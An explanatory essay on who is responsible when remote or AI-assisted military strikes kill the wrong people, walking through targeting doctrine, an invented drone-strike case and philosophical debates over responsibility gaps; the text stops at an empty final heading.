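# The accountability gap in remote and autonomous warfare when a human remains in the loop

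## How a remote or AI-assisted strike is decided

Armed forces now carry out many of their attacks from far away, with drones and long-range missiles, and some use software to find or rank the people and buildings they attack. Most of these strikes still need a person's approval, an arrangement called a human in the loop. Some approved strikes still kill the wrong people, which raises two questions about accountability. The first is whether anyone deserves blame, given what each person controlled and knew. The second is whether any court, commander or government makes someone explain the deaths and bear the consequences. The answers to both depend on how many people handle a target before the strike and what information each of them has.

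### From intelligence to assessment

Militaries call the sequence from intelligence to strike to assessment the kill chain or the targeting process. It differs between countries. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine, divides it into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission execution and combat assessment. Staff can run some phases at the same time and return to others. It is easier to see who does what by following a single target through eight steps.

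The joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services in an operation, first issues guidance on which targets matter most, what counts as an adequate identification, and who may validate and approve targets on the commander's behalf. Intelligence staff then set priorities for collection and analysis. Their analysts examine intercepted signals, aerial images and informants' reports, and are often the last people in the chain to see this material. Software can be used even at this stage. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes programs that compare data on a person's daily habits with data on people already under suspicion, and flag the person as a possible target if the two correlate.

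The next step is nomination. Under American doctrine, the component commands (air, land, sea and others) develop targets and propose them for a joint list. A specialist called a targeteer turns the intelligence into a file. Slides on targeting from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War (ISMLLW, 2018) include a sample entry for a headquarters. It lists a reference number, a short description, the type of bomb, the desired effect ("neutralize"), the reason for the attack and the label "HUMINT/SIGINT", which means that the intelligence came from human sources and intercepted signals. The label shows the kinds of source but not how good they are. A real target folder contains much more than the slide, but the evidence is still summarized as it moves through the process.

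Intelligence staff, or others with the delegated power, then verify the target. They check that the person or object is what the nominating unit believes it to be, fits the commander's guidance, and is not on the no-strike list of protected places. A coordination board may bring the components and staff together to review the target list. Verifiers can catch a mistaken identity if they go back to the underlying intelligence, but they probably won't if they only confirm that the file is complete.

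A military lawyer, called a staff judge advocate in the US, then reviews the proposal against the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force. The lawyer advises but does not make the decision, and the advice depends on facts that other people supplied. An attack on the man in the file may well be lawful if he is an enemy fighter, but the lawyer seldom has an independent way to find out whether he is.

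International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties that run through this review:

- Distinction: attackers must tell fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and direct attacks only at the former.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
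- Precaution: they must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that these duties apply to any use of force, with or without AI. In a submission to the United Nations, it adds that the duties bind the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, and that a machine cannot fulfill them on anyone's behalf.

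Staff must also estimate the civilian harm, which in practice overlaps with the legal review. The ISMLLW slides use a five-level scale. Levels one to four correspond to shrinking distances, from 500 metres to 20 metres, and level five is an estimate of casualties. The sample headquarters is at level five, with the note "D:250, N:12" and a restriction to attack at night only. The figures presumably stand for expected casualties by day and by night, in which case the same bomb on the same building would cause about twenty times as many casualties at noon as at midnight. The estimate can therefore change the hour of an attack or the choice of weapon, as well as stop the attack. However, staff count only the people around the target, so a civilian mistakenly chosen as the target is not counted.

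The joint force commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves strikes. In what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call deliberate targeting, the commander approves a prioritised list of known targets in advance, so one decision may cover many of them. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. Staff follow a shorter process (find, fix, track, target, engage) and have much less time for each check. Strikes on moving cars often use dynamic targeting.

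A crew carries out the launch. For a large drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, a pilot flies the aircraft and releases the weapon while a sensor operator works the camera and holds a laser on the target. They watch live video, sometimes for hours, and can notice things that nobody further up the chain of command has seen, such as a child running towards the car. They can rarely identify the driver from the video, and the identification came to them with the order.

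The last step is assessment, in which the components report whether the attack had the effect the commander wanted. Planners use these reports to decide what to attack next. Much of this work relies on aerial images, from which it is hard to tell who was inside a burnt-out car.

### Distance, automation and the place of the person

The phrase "drone strike" conflates remote warfare, in which people use force from far away, with automation, in which they hand tasks over to machines. Each can occur without the other. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it dives on its target and explodes. Its earlier versions were remotely controlled with little automation. Operators largely flew them by hand and gave up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The crew of a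 Patriot air-defence battery, by contrast, sits close to its launchers and can leave the firing to the system.

Automation takes two forms, decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. Decision-support software finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the decision to attack to people. According to press reports cited by Blanchard and Bruun, Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. The American military's Maven Smart System, which connects sensor feeds, algorithms and operators, also supports targeting decisions. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars unaided since the early 1990s, arguably meets this definition. An autonomous weapon need not contain AI, and some writers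 count landmines in this category.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something intervenes, whereas the same error in decision-support software hurts nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun also point out that an autonomous weapon operates only during a mission, while decision-support software can shape a strike from the drafting of target lists to the assessment afterwards. A person who approves a strike may therefore be choosing among options that software has already narrowed.

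How much is left for the person to do is the subject of another set of terms:

| Term | What the person does | Fielded example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each attack before it happens | Anduril's Altius drone, as its operators reportedly use it |
| Human on the loop | Supervises, and can stop an attack that will otherwise go ahead | Patriot in "auto-fire" mode |
| Human out of the loop | Activates the weapon and takes no further part | Russia's V2U, if Ukrainian intelligence is right about it |

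The same weapon can put its operator in the loop or on it, depending on how it is used. A Patriot crew is in the loop in manual mode, when it fires each missile itself, but a change of mode moves it onto the loop. The Altius's maker says it can run a whole mission under mere supervision, yet Just Security reports that in the field an operator has had to make the final call on each target. The Pentagon's categories likewise depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the weapon is, according to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs Congress. The governing order, Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous even when a supervisor can override it, according to the text in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

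This directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the United States has deliberately left open. As Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it does not require a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often say it does. The lowest of the directive's three levels of autonomy is the semi-autonomous weapon, which may engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It can be unclear whether a strike fits this category. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If a drone then finds a single tank behind a barn, it is hard to say whether the operator "selected" that tank, or whether the commander who approved the original target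 is responsible for an unlawful attack on it.

International definitions of autonomous weapons exclude most of these strikes. In September 2026 the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a text about autonomous weapons, which The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes as non-binding. The text covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by their operator. The chair of the United Nations session explained that this includes weapons whose users set a class of targets in advance and let the system pick objects within that class. The text does not cover a drone strike in which an officer approves each target, or the software that proposed the target. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) urges states to open treaty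 negotiations at their review conference in November, but a treaty with that scope would not settle who is accountable when a human in the loop approves the wrong target.

Most autonomous weapons have so far been used against objects, which are easier targets than people. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often with a human supervisor, and warns that militaries are loosening those limits. The question of blame is sharpest when the target is a suspected individual in a populated area, software is used earlier in the process and a human gives final approval. That approval amounts to meaningful human control only if the person understands the system and the situation well enough for the outcome to count as theirs, which varies from case to case.

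### An invented case: the car strike

In a hypothetical strike, a military is looking for a man who builds bombs for an armed group. Its software compares the movements of thousands of phones with his known habits and links one phone to him with a high score. The phone belongs to an electrician who has been repairing generators at two of the houses where the bomb-maker stays.

The analyst sees the score and a map of the matching visits, but has no figure for how often such matches are wrong. Finding nothing that contradicts this one, the analyst passes the phone on as the bomb-maker's. The targeteer builds a strike file for the phone, proposing a small missile and a stretch of open road. The lawyer reads that the man is a member of the armed group and that the road is empty, and does not object. The commander has twenty minutes before the car reaches a town, and approves the strike based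 on a one-page summary and an estimate of no civilian casualties. The drone pilot and the sensor operator receive the phone's position and find a car there. They can see a driver but can't see into the back seat. The sensor operator holds the laser on the roof and the pilot fires, killing the electrician, his wife and their two children.

Six people passed the target on, and none of them meant to kill a family. Each relied on work someone else had done and had some chance to stop the strike.

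### Three views of who answers

According to the gap view, distance and automation leave some wrongful deaths with nobody who can rightly answer for them, because people far from the scene act on outputs they cannot properly check. Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law, makes a legal version of this claim in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. He argues that the law on who bears responsibility when autonomous weapons kill the wrong person has not caught up.

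According to the traceability view, the command structure determines who had which duty at each step, and files, logs and recordings let investigators reconstruct who did what, when and on what information. The Department of Defense starts from a similar premise when it requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to take appropriate care and comply with the law of war.

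On the policy view, the technology does not change who is responsible for a strike, and any gap comes from what governments and militaries choose to record, investigate, publish and punish. Different choices would close the gap without any change to the drones or software.

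## What counts as an accountability gap

"Accountability gap" can mean that nobody deserves blame for deaths like those of the electrician and his family, or that nobody has to answer for them. These problems need different remedies. Punishing an officer would be unfair if nobody deserves blame, but if somebody does, the failure lies with whoever decided not to investigate.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

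A person is morally responsible for an outcome if others can fairly blame or credit them for it, given what they controlled and knew. A pilot who recognises children in a car and fires anyway is responsible for killing them. A pilot who fires with no way of seeing the children also causes their deaths, but is generally not morally responsible for them.

Accountability is a practice that needs at least two parties. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) takes its definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, who describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can question them and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. After the car strike, the forum could be a court martial, a parliamentary committee or an inquiry inside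 the air force. A press statement regretting the loss of life would not be enough, because it gives nobody the chance to ask questions or impose consequences.

Legal liability is what the law makes someone bear. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) divides it into compensation, which repays victims, and punishment, which makes wrongdoers suffer and publicly condemns them. Compensation does not have to depend on proof of fault, because legislators can set up an insurance fund or impose strict liability, under which someone pays even if they were careful. By contrast, punishment for serious crimes usually requires mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness.

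A state can also be responsible. International law treats the acts of a state's armed forces as the state's own, so if the car strike broke the law of war, the state owes reparation even if no court has convicted a soldier.

With small changes to the facts of the car strike, any of these can be present without the others. If the analyst had read a warning that the software often confuses suspects with tradesmen, and passed the phone on without mentioning it, the analyst would be responsible, but nobody would be accountable if the air force closed the file within a week. If the air force demoted the sensor operator for missing three passengers whom the camera could not show, the operator would suffer consequences without being responsible. The government might pay the electrician's brother compensation while denying that anyone did wrong. And the state might have failed in its duty to verify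 targets because nobody in the defence ministry ordered a test of the software, even though no single official's share in that omission amounts to a crime.

### Five kinds of gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the phrase "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the phrase covers at least four problems, and that gaps can arise without machines that learn.

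A culpability gap exists when people have contributed to a wrongful harm but each has a legitimate excuse, because none of them could reasonably have foreseen or prevented it. The car strike involves such a gap if the analyst could not have found out how often the software mismatches phones, and everyone after the analyst was entitled to rely on the match. Large bureaucracies produced such cases long before AI, since many people each contribute a little to a decision. Software that learns is also opaque, which makes its effects harder to foresee and control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can expect to have an excuse have less reason to be careful.

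In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own conduct to one another. *Four Responsibility Gaps* gives the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient because a deep-learning system produced it. Similarly, if the electrician's brother asked the analyst in the car strike why the air force had picked that phone, the analyst could show him the map of matching visits but could not explain why the software gave them so much weight.

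A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that as agencies automate, discretion moves from officials who deal with people in person to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, whose work the public seldom sees. A parliamentary committee investigating the car strike might learn that a contractor built the matching software and treats its method as a trade secret. Armed forces have also long created this gap by classifying files.

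An active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs, when the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or recognise it but lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give a military example. Soldiers with a new AI-based weapon know that they must obey international law, but they use the weapon illegally because their training was inadequate or they could not resist pressure from their superiors. The car strike would involve the same kind of gap if a targeteer knew that someone should ask for the software's error rate but kept quiet because the unit was behind on its files.

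Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, objects that these problems differ too much in their causes and remedies to belong under one heading. For example, making the software explainable might satisfy the parliamentary committee and still leave nobody to blame for the deaths. The objection is a good reason to distinguish a culpability gap, where no one can rightly be blamed, from a public accountability gap, where no one answers for what happened, whether or not anyone deserves blame. Failures of active responsibility are better understood as causes of wrongful strikes than as gaps that follow them, and sometimes the person who failed is the one to blame, as the targeteer who kept quiet may be.

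Danaher adds a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but may find no one who deserves it. He cites experiments by Carlsmith and Darley in which people tended to punish in proportion to the wrong and the wrongdoer's blameworthiness. As robots cause more harm, people will look for someone blameworthy to punish. The robot is not a fit target because it lacks the mental capacities that blame requires. Its makers may not be fit targets either, if they neither intended nor recklessly risked what the robot later learned to do. Danaher thinks the frustrated wish to punish could lead people to find scapegoats or lose trust in the law.

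Danaher sets military cases aside, but an autonomous munition that mistook a family car for an army truck would fit his argument. He thinks remotely piloted drones would not, because they are tools whose controllers can still be blamed. That is convincing for a pilot who can see what is in front of the camera, but less so for the car strike, where the pilot controlled the missile but not the identification, which came from software and an analyst the pilot had never met. Decision-support software can therefore raise Danaher's problem even when a person flies the aircraft and fires the weapon.

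Danaher concedes that strict believers in retribution would see no gap here, since on their theory nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Kraaijeveld (2020) goes further in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, arguing that the way people come to have the intuitions behind the wish to punish gives no reason to trust them. If he is right, public anger after a strike is no evidence that a culprit exists, though governments will still feel pressure to produce one.

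### Who deserves blame and who gets it

An accountability gap can mean either that no one meets the conditions for being blamed for a wrongful death, or that no one is in fact blamed or punished for it.

| | Someone bears the blame | No one bears the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deserves it | Working accountability | Impunity |
| No one deserves it | Scapegoating | No one to blame |

If a court martial convicts the analyst who hid the warning about tradesmen, accountability has worked. If the air force closes the file instead, the analyst has impunity. The demoted sensor operator is a scapegoat. Longo (2026) writes in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of people working with drone swarms, that operators are especially exposed to scapegoating. Unless an organisation specifies who answers for what, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system, whom researchers call a moral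 crumple zone. Longo also warns that operators can keep formal responsibility while losing any practical means to interrupt the system or disagree with it.

This table covers only blame and punishment. Requiring a commander to explain a blameless strike at an inquiry does not scapegoat anyone. Without an inquiry, outsiders usually cannot tell whether someone at fault went unpunished or no one was to blame, because both cases end with a closed file and no charges. A military that does not investigate therefore cannot credibly claim that its mistakes were blameless.

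The table is also a simplification, because one strike can combine scapegoating and impunity, as when the sensor operator loses rank and a negligent commander keeps his. Blame also comes in degrees. Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that people can assign under leading theories and the amount they strongly feel is warranted. His example, taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. Similarly, if each of the six people in the car strike was slightly careless, six reprimands might be what they deserve and still seem far too little for four deaths.

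### Accidents and true gaps

Some harms with no one to blame are accidents. Da Silva gives the example of a storm that destroys a house after everyone has taken reasonable precautions. Nobody in the debate thinks this is a gap, even though the owner may want a culprit. He reports three conditions from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that distinguish a true gap from an accident. First, the act is done by a "merely minimal agent", an entity such as a robot that acts but is not a moral agent. Second, no one is responsible for what it does. Third, a human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

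The conditions fit an autonomous weapon more easily than the car strike, in which humans approved and fired the missile, but they can still help when applied to the identification. Suppose a human analyst had matched the phone to the bomb-maker from the same records. If a careful analyst could have made the same mistake, the deaths were an excusable accident, and the use of software made no difference to who was to blame. But if a careful analyst would have considered that a tradesman might visit the same houses, an analyst who didn't would deserve blame. When software makes a mistake for which an analyst would have been blamed, and nobody later in the process could have caught it, nobody is to blame and there is a true accountability gap.

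Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller are less worried by such cases. Bridges sometimes collapse although their builders took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. They argue that society can accept the same of AI if the technology reduces risk overall and for each person exposed to it, and if the tolerated rate of failure is as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable but reply that this argument assumes what is in dispute, since engineers have settled standards of care for bridges and no comparable standards yet exist for AI. They also object to leaving the threshold to experts. Courts used to let doctors alone define medical negligence, and have been moving away from this because professional opinion can be too conservative or self-interested. The same worry applies to a targeting staff that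 decides for itself how many wrong matches are tolerable, while the people in the cars bear the risk and have no say.

Many apparent gaps also close once an investigator examines earlier decisions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for choosing to use an unpredictable system that then unlawfully kills civilians, even if nobody could have predicted the particular error. In the car strike, a senior officer may be culpable for putting the software into service knowing that its error rate was unknown, even if nobody foresaw that it would pick the electrician.

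### Separating the technology from the rules

Supporters of the gap view and the policy view disagree about what causes a gap. It can help to compare cases where the same technology is used under different rules, and cases where different technologies are used under the same rules.

One test is to keep the drone and the phone-matching software the same and change the rules around them. Under the new rules, the military must measure how often the matches are wrong and tell every analyst. An analyst needs a second, independent source before identifying a phone as the bomb-maker's. A named officer answers for each identification and has the time and authority to refuse it. An outside body investigates every report of civilian deaths and publishes its findings. If someone would then properly answer for a death like the electrician's, the old rules caused the gap. Any wrongful deaths for which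 no one would be to blame even under the best workable rules reflect a gap intrinsic to the technology.

Some rules would make the comparison too easy. A ban on the software would close any gap it causes, but the technology would no longer be held constant. A rule that the commander takes the blame for every error, whatever he knew, would always identify someone to blame, but that person would sometimes be a scapegoat. Danaher considers a civilian version, in which senior managers answer for whatever their company's robots do. He thinks announcing the rule in advance makes them fairer targets, but a strict version may still punish them more than they deserve. The new rules have to give people the knowledge and control that would justify blaming them.

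The other comparison keeps the original rules but replaces the software with analysts who compare phone records by hand, or the drone with a crewed jet. If the same mistake happens and the air force closes the case just as quickly, neither software nor distance created the impunity. The technology has contributed if the analysts would have had to write down reasons that a reviewer could challenge, and the software replaced those reasons with a score.

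A rule and a piece of software can cause an accountability gap together. A rule that lets one analyst approve matches alone may do little damage when people produce five matches a week, but a great deal when software produces two hundred a day. The military could then close the gap by changing either the rule or the software.

The second comparison also supplies the baseline for measuring any gap. Armed forces killed the wrong people, and often punished nobody, long before they had targeting software. Any technology would look bad compared with an imaginary army in which every mistake led to a fair trial. Suppose 30 of every 100 wrongful strikes planned with software leave no one to blame. If the figure for similar strikes planned without it is 28, the software has added very little to the gap. If that figure is 5, the software accounts for most of the gap. The strikes must be similar in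 time pressure, type of target and quality of intelligence, or the difference may have nothing to do with automation. Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, makes a comparison of this kind with human soldiers.

The number of strikes with no one to blame can also rise while their share of all strikes stays the same. If software lets an air force strike three times as often and nothing else changes, three times as many strikes will end with no one to blame. More families will then get no answer, even though it is no harder than before to hold someone accountable for any given strike.

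### Is the idea confused or harmless?

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman separates those who doubt that technology creates responsibility gaps, such as Daniel Tigard, from those who accept that the gaps exist but see little reason for concern, such as Peter Königs.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Tigard rejects the assumption that AI creates a responsibility gap. He finds it among both pessimists, who want to halt AI systems, and optimists, who want to bridge the gap. Blame is only one of several practices for holding people responsible. As Da Silva summarises the argument, some apparent gaps disappear because people can be held responsible through another practice, such as demanding reasons. The commander in the car strike may be blameless and still owe the electrician's brother a full account of why he approved it.

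Tigard is right that a lack of blame does not excuse anyone from explaining. But Da Silva notes that if responsibility takes several forms, gaps can too, and filling one may leave another open. It is not obvious that an explanation can fill a culpability gap when victims need redress. How much this matters depends on how central blame is to responsibility, which philosophers were debating long before AI. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the current dispute to that debate about the "reactive attitudes", feelings such as resentment and gratitude that people direct at one another.

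Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, thinks the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and wants to replace it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The car strike lends some support to splitting the concept. The analyst could have stopped the file but did not know the error rate, while the contractor may have known the rate but had no say over the strike.

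Königs accepts that gaps may arise but thinks we need not be too concerned about them. He argues that they can plausibly occur only when the harm did not come from carelessness or malice, so negligent programmers and operators remain blameworthy and keep their incentive to be careful. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this position contradicts itself, because responsibility is a good thing and a gap is a lack of it, so admitting a gap means admitting a problem.

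This argument about words shows at most that a gap is bad to some degree, and Königs could agree but say it is only slightly bad. Champagne also says that responsibility gaps arise only from autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will. No phone-matching program has that kind of autonomy, so by his account the car strike would involve no responsibility gap.

The philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas compares AI to an arrow, and holds that a soldier who shoots one after taking all reasonable precautions is not responsible if it kills the wrong person. Champagne objects that the comparison treats the machine's error as a malfunction, when the harder case is a machine that functions in an unexpected way. The phone-matching software did not malfunction, because it looked for a phone that visited the bomb-maker's houses and the electrician's phone did.

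Königs's reassurance also depends on knowing what counts as careless, which is still unsettled for targeting software. Without a written standard, officers cannot check whether they were careful enough, and they may sincerely believe they were. Even with a clear standard, they would have an incentive to take care only if someone investigated and punished those who fell short. Königs's argument concerns cases in which nobody deserves blame, so it offers no reassurance about an analyst who hid a warning and kept the job.

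## Whether an unpredictable weapon leaves no one to blame

The best-known argument that some deaths in war leave no one to blame starts from machines that learn, because their behaviour is hard to predict. It combines claims that Matthias made in *The responsibility gap* (2004) with claims that Sparrow made in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
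2. Nobody has enough control over what a learning weapon does, and nobody can foresee it.
3. So neither the designers of the weapon nor the commander who sends it out deserve blame when it kills wrongly.
4. The weapon cannot deserve blame either.
5. A just war requires that someone can rightly answer for the deaths in it.
6. So using such weapons in war is wrong.

Neither author defends every step of the argument. Matthias does not discuss just war and thinks it unrealistic to give up learning machines. Sparrow concludes that the weapons are unethical, but he means machines far more independent than any that existed when he wrote.

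### Learning lifts and robot soldiers

Matthias starts from the ordinary rule that someone who uses a candle properly and still burns down the house is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Users can control a machine because the operating manual describes what it will do, and they accept responsibility for the results when they switch it on. No manual can describe in advance what a machine will do if it keeps learning in use. In one of his examples, the software that runs an office tower's lifts adapts to the building's traffic, and one day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the software had changed its own settings since it was installed.

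Matthias gives two technical reasons why such errors are hard to prevent. A neural network contains no readable list of rules, so engineers can only feed it test cases and see what comes out. Software that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors to learn. Almost all his examples are civilian, though he briefly mentions missile targeting systems. He concludes that law and moral practice must find a way to deal with the gap.

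Sparrow says that many autonomous weapons of his day, which could steer themselves or pursue a target to some extent, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. His argument concerns future robots that would act on something like their own beliefs and values and revise them through experience. He imagines a robot aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. It has not mistaken them for a threat, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial when a robot does it.

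Sparrow first considers blaming the programmers. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander gave the robot orders, but the orders did not determine what it did. Sparrow also doubts that the robot can be punished, because he thinks punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer in a way that other people could pity. A robot capable of that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would no longer spare a life. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and credits Sparrow with its fullest statement.

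The requirement that someone answer for deaths in war rests partly on respect. Sparrow writes that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The requirement also has a practical basis, since nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the people responsible. Sparrow accepts that wars produce accidents for which no one is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result. An army could make the commander answer for whatever the robot does, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair.

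### Blame for taking a risk

Sparrow himself raises the most damaging objection. If a weapon's autonomy means only that nobody can always predict what it will do, using it may be much like firing long-range artillery. The officer who orders the fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and remains responsible when they do. Sparrow thinks this is an odd way to treat weapons that choose their own targets and are valued by armies for their accuracy. But a weapon can be much more accurate than artillery and still have an error rate. Today's targeting software also has no purposes of its own. It matches phones or recognises the outline of a tank because people set it to, so the comparison with artillery is a good one.

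In his later paper *Robots and respect*, Sparrow asks whether the robot does the killing or is only the means by which people kill. He concedes that if it is only a means, the charge that using it fails to respect the enemy's humanity depends largely on convention, but he still favours a ban.

Matthias argues that an error rate does not help to settle who is responsible. Even if 97 per cent of lifts run within one per cent of their best performance, he says, this guarantees nothing about any particular lift. He is right that a commander can't use an error rate to predict which strike will go wrong. But people often deserve blame for harms that they could foresee only as a possibility. A driver who speeds past a school does not know whether a child will step into the road, but is still to blame for hitting one who does. The driver chooses whether to take the risk and knows roughly how large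 it is. A commander can be in the same position if someone has tested the weapon and told him the results.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, also rejects the step that excuses the commander. In his view, the argument falsely assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. A commander who can keep a drone on the ground controls whether the people in its path are in danger, even if he cannot control which of them it hits.

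Sparrow compares his robots to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use the same comparison to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted children and armed them, and nobody doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible for the killings they carried out. Kony wanted those killings, but Simpson and Müller think someone can be responsible without any such intention. Giving a task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligent, as when a driving instructor hands a learner the car keys and stays at home. An officer who deploys a robot that isn't good enough at telling soldiers from civilians is negligent in the same way.

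This reply works only if handing over the task was careless. Simpson and Müller accept that some killings by children leave no one fully responsible. Their example is a 1993 case in Britain in which two ten-year-olds murdered a toddler, assuming the ten-year-olds' parents could not have foreseen it. A weapon that passed demanding tests and then did something nobody had reason to expect would be closer to that case than to Kony's army.

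### Errors that a safety standard permits

Simpson and Müller assign blame according to a "tolerance level", which is how reliable a weapon ought to be. Public authorities must set and enforce the level, engineers must build the weapon to meet it, and commanders must use the weapon only in the conditions it was approved for. If a wrongful death happens because one of these parties failed in its duty, that party is to blame.

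However, the standard permits some errors unless it demands perfection. Simpson and Müller imagine a permissible weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. If everyone has done their job, no one is to blame for those deaths. They therefore accept a gap, though a much smaller one than Sparrow's. Compensation may still be due, as when a malaria drug that was rightly sold causes hallucinations in one patient in a thousand.

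In the drug example, one patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug is as safe as it should be, because that depends on how many other people took it and what happened to them. Similarly, investigators cannot tell from one wrongful strike whether the weapon met its standard. They need the results of all its other strikes, including those nobody complained about.

As with bridges, Simpson and Müller accept these blameless deaths only if the weapon lowers the risk to each person exposed to it, here compared with an army made up entirely of humans. A smaller total number of deaths is not enough. They explain why with an example, partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman, of 20 million people who each start with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying:

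| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Fewer people die under Policy F than under E, but a million people face five times their original risk so that others can be safer. Under G the benefits are unequal, but everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller argue that a good enough autonomous weapon would be like G, because the soldiers it replaces would face no risk from the fighting and enemy civilians would face less than they do now.

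Whether any real weapon would lower the risk in this way is a factual question, which Simpson and Müller call deep and difficult. They are most confident about combat in the air, under water and in nearly uninhabited places, and about targets such as armoured vehicles, which have a distinctive shape and heat signature. A man in a car who might be a bomb-maker has no such distinguishing features. The comparison must also account for any extra attacks the weapon makes possible.

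### Accepting responsibility in advance

A commander might offer, before an unpredictable weapon is launched, to take responsibility for any deaths for which no one would otherwise be to blame. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard call this a moral gambit. The people who design or deploy the weapon hope that nothing goes wrong and agree to bear responsibility if something does. Taddeo and Blanchard would allow the gambit for non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones.

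A commander who makes a declaration of this kind owes the victims' families an explanation, and may also have promised to resign or accept a penalty. But the declaration cannot make him guilty. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay the bank if the friend runs off with the money, but has not stolen anything. Similarly, a commander who took every reasonable precaution does not become blameworthy for an unforeseeable death by signing a form beforehand. Sparrow's worry about unfairness applies if the penalty is a punishment that implies guilt, and especially if a junior officer signed because a superior told them to.

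Signing beforehand may still help, because a commander who knows he will have to answer for a weapon has a reason to ask how well it works. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives" as a way to enable moral and legal responsibility for autonomous weapons. Such a document will be worth more if the signer knows the weapon's weaknesses and has the power to refuse to use it.

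### Control before launch

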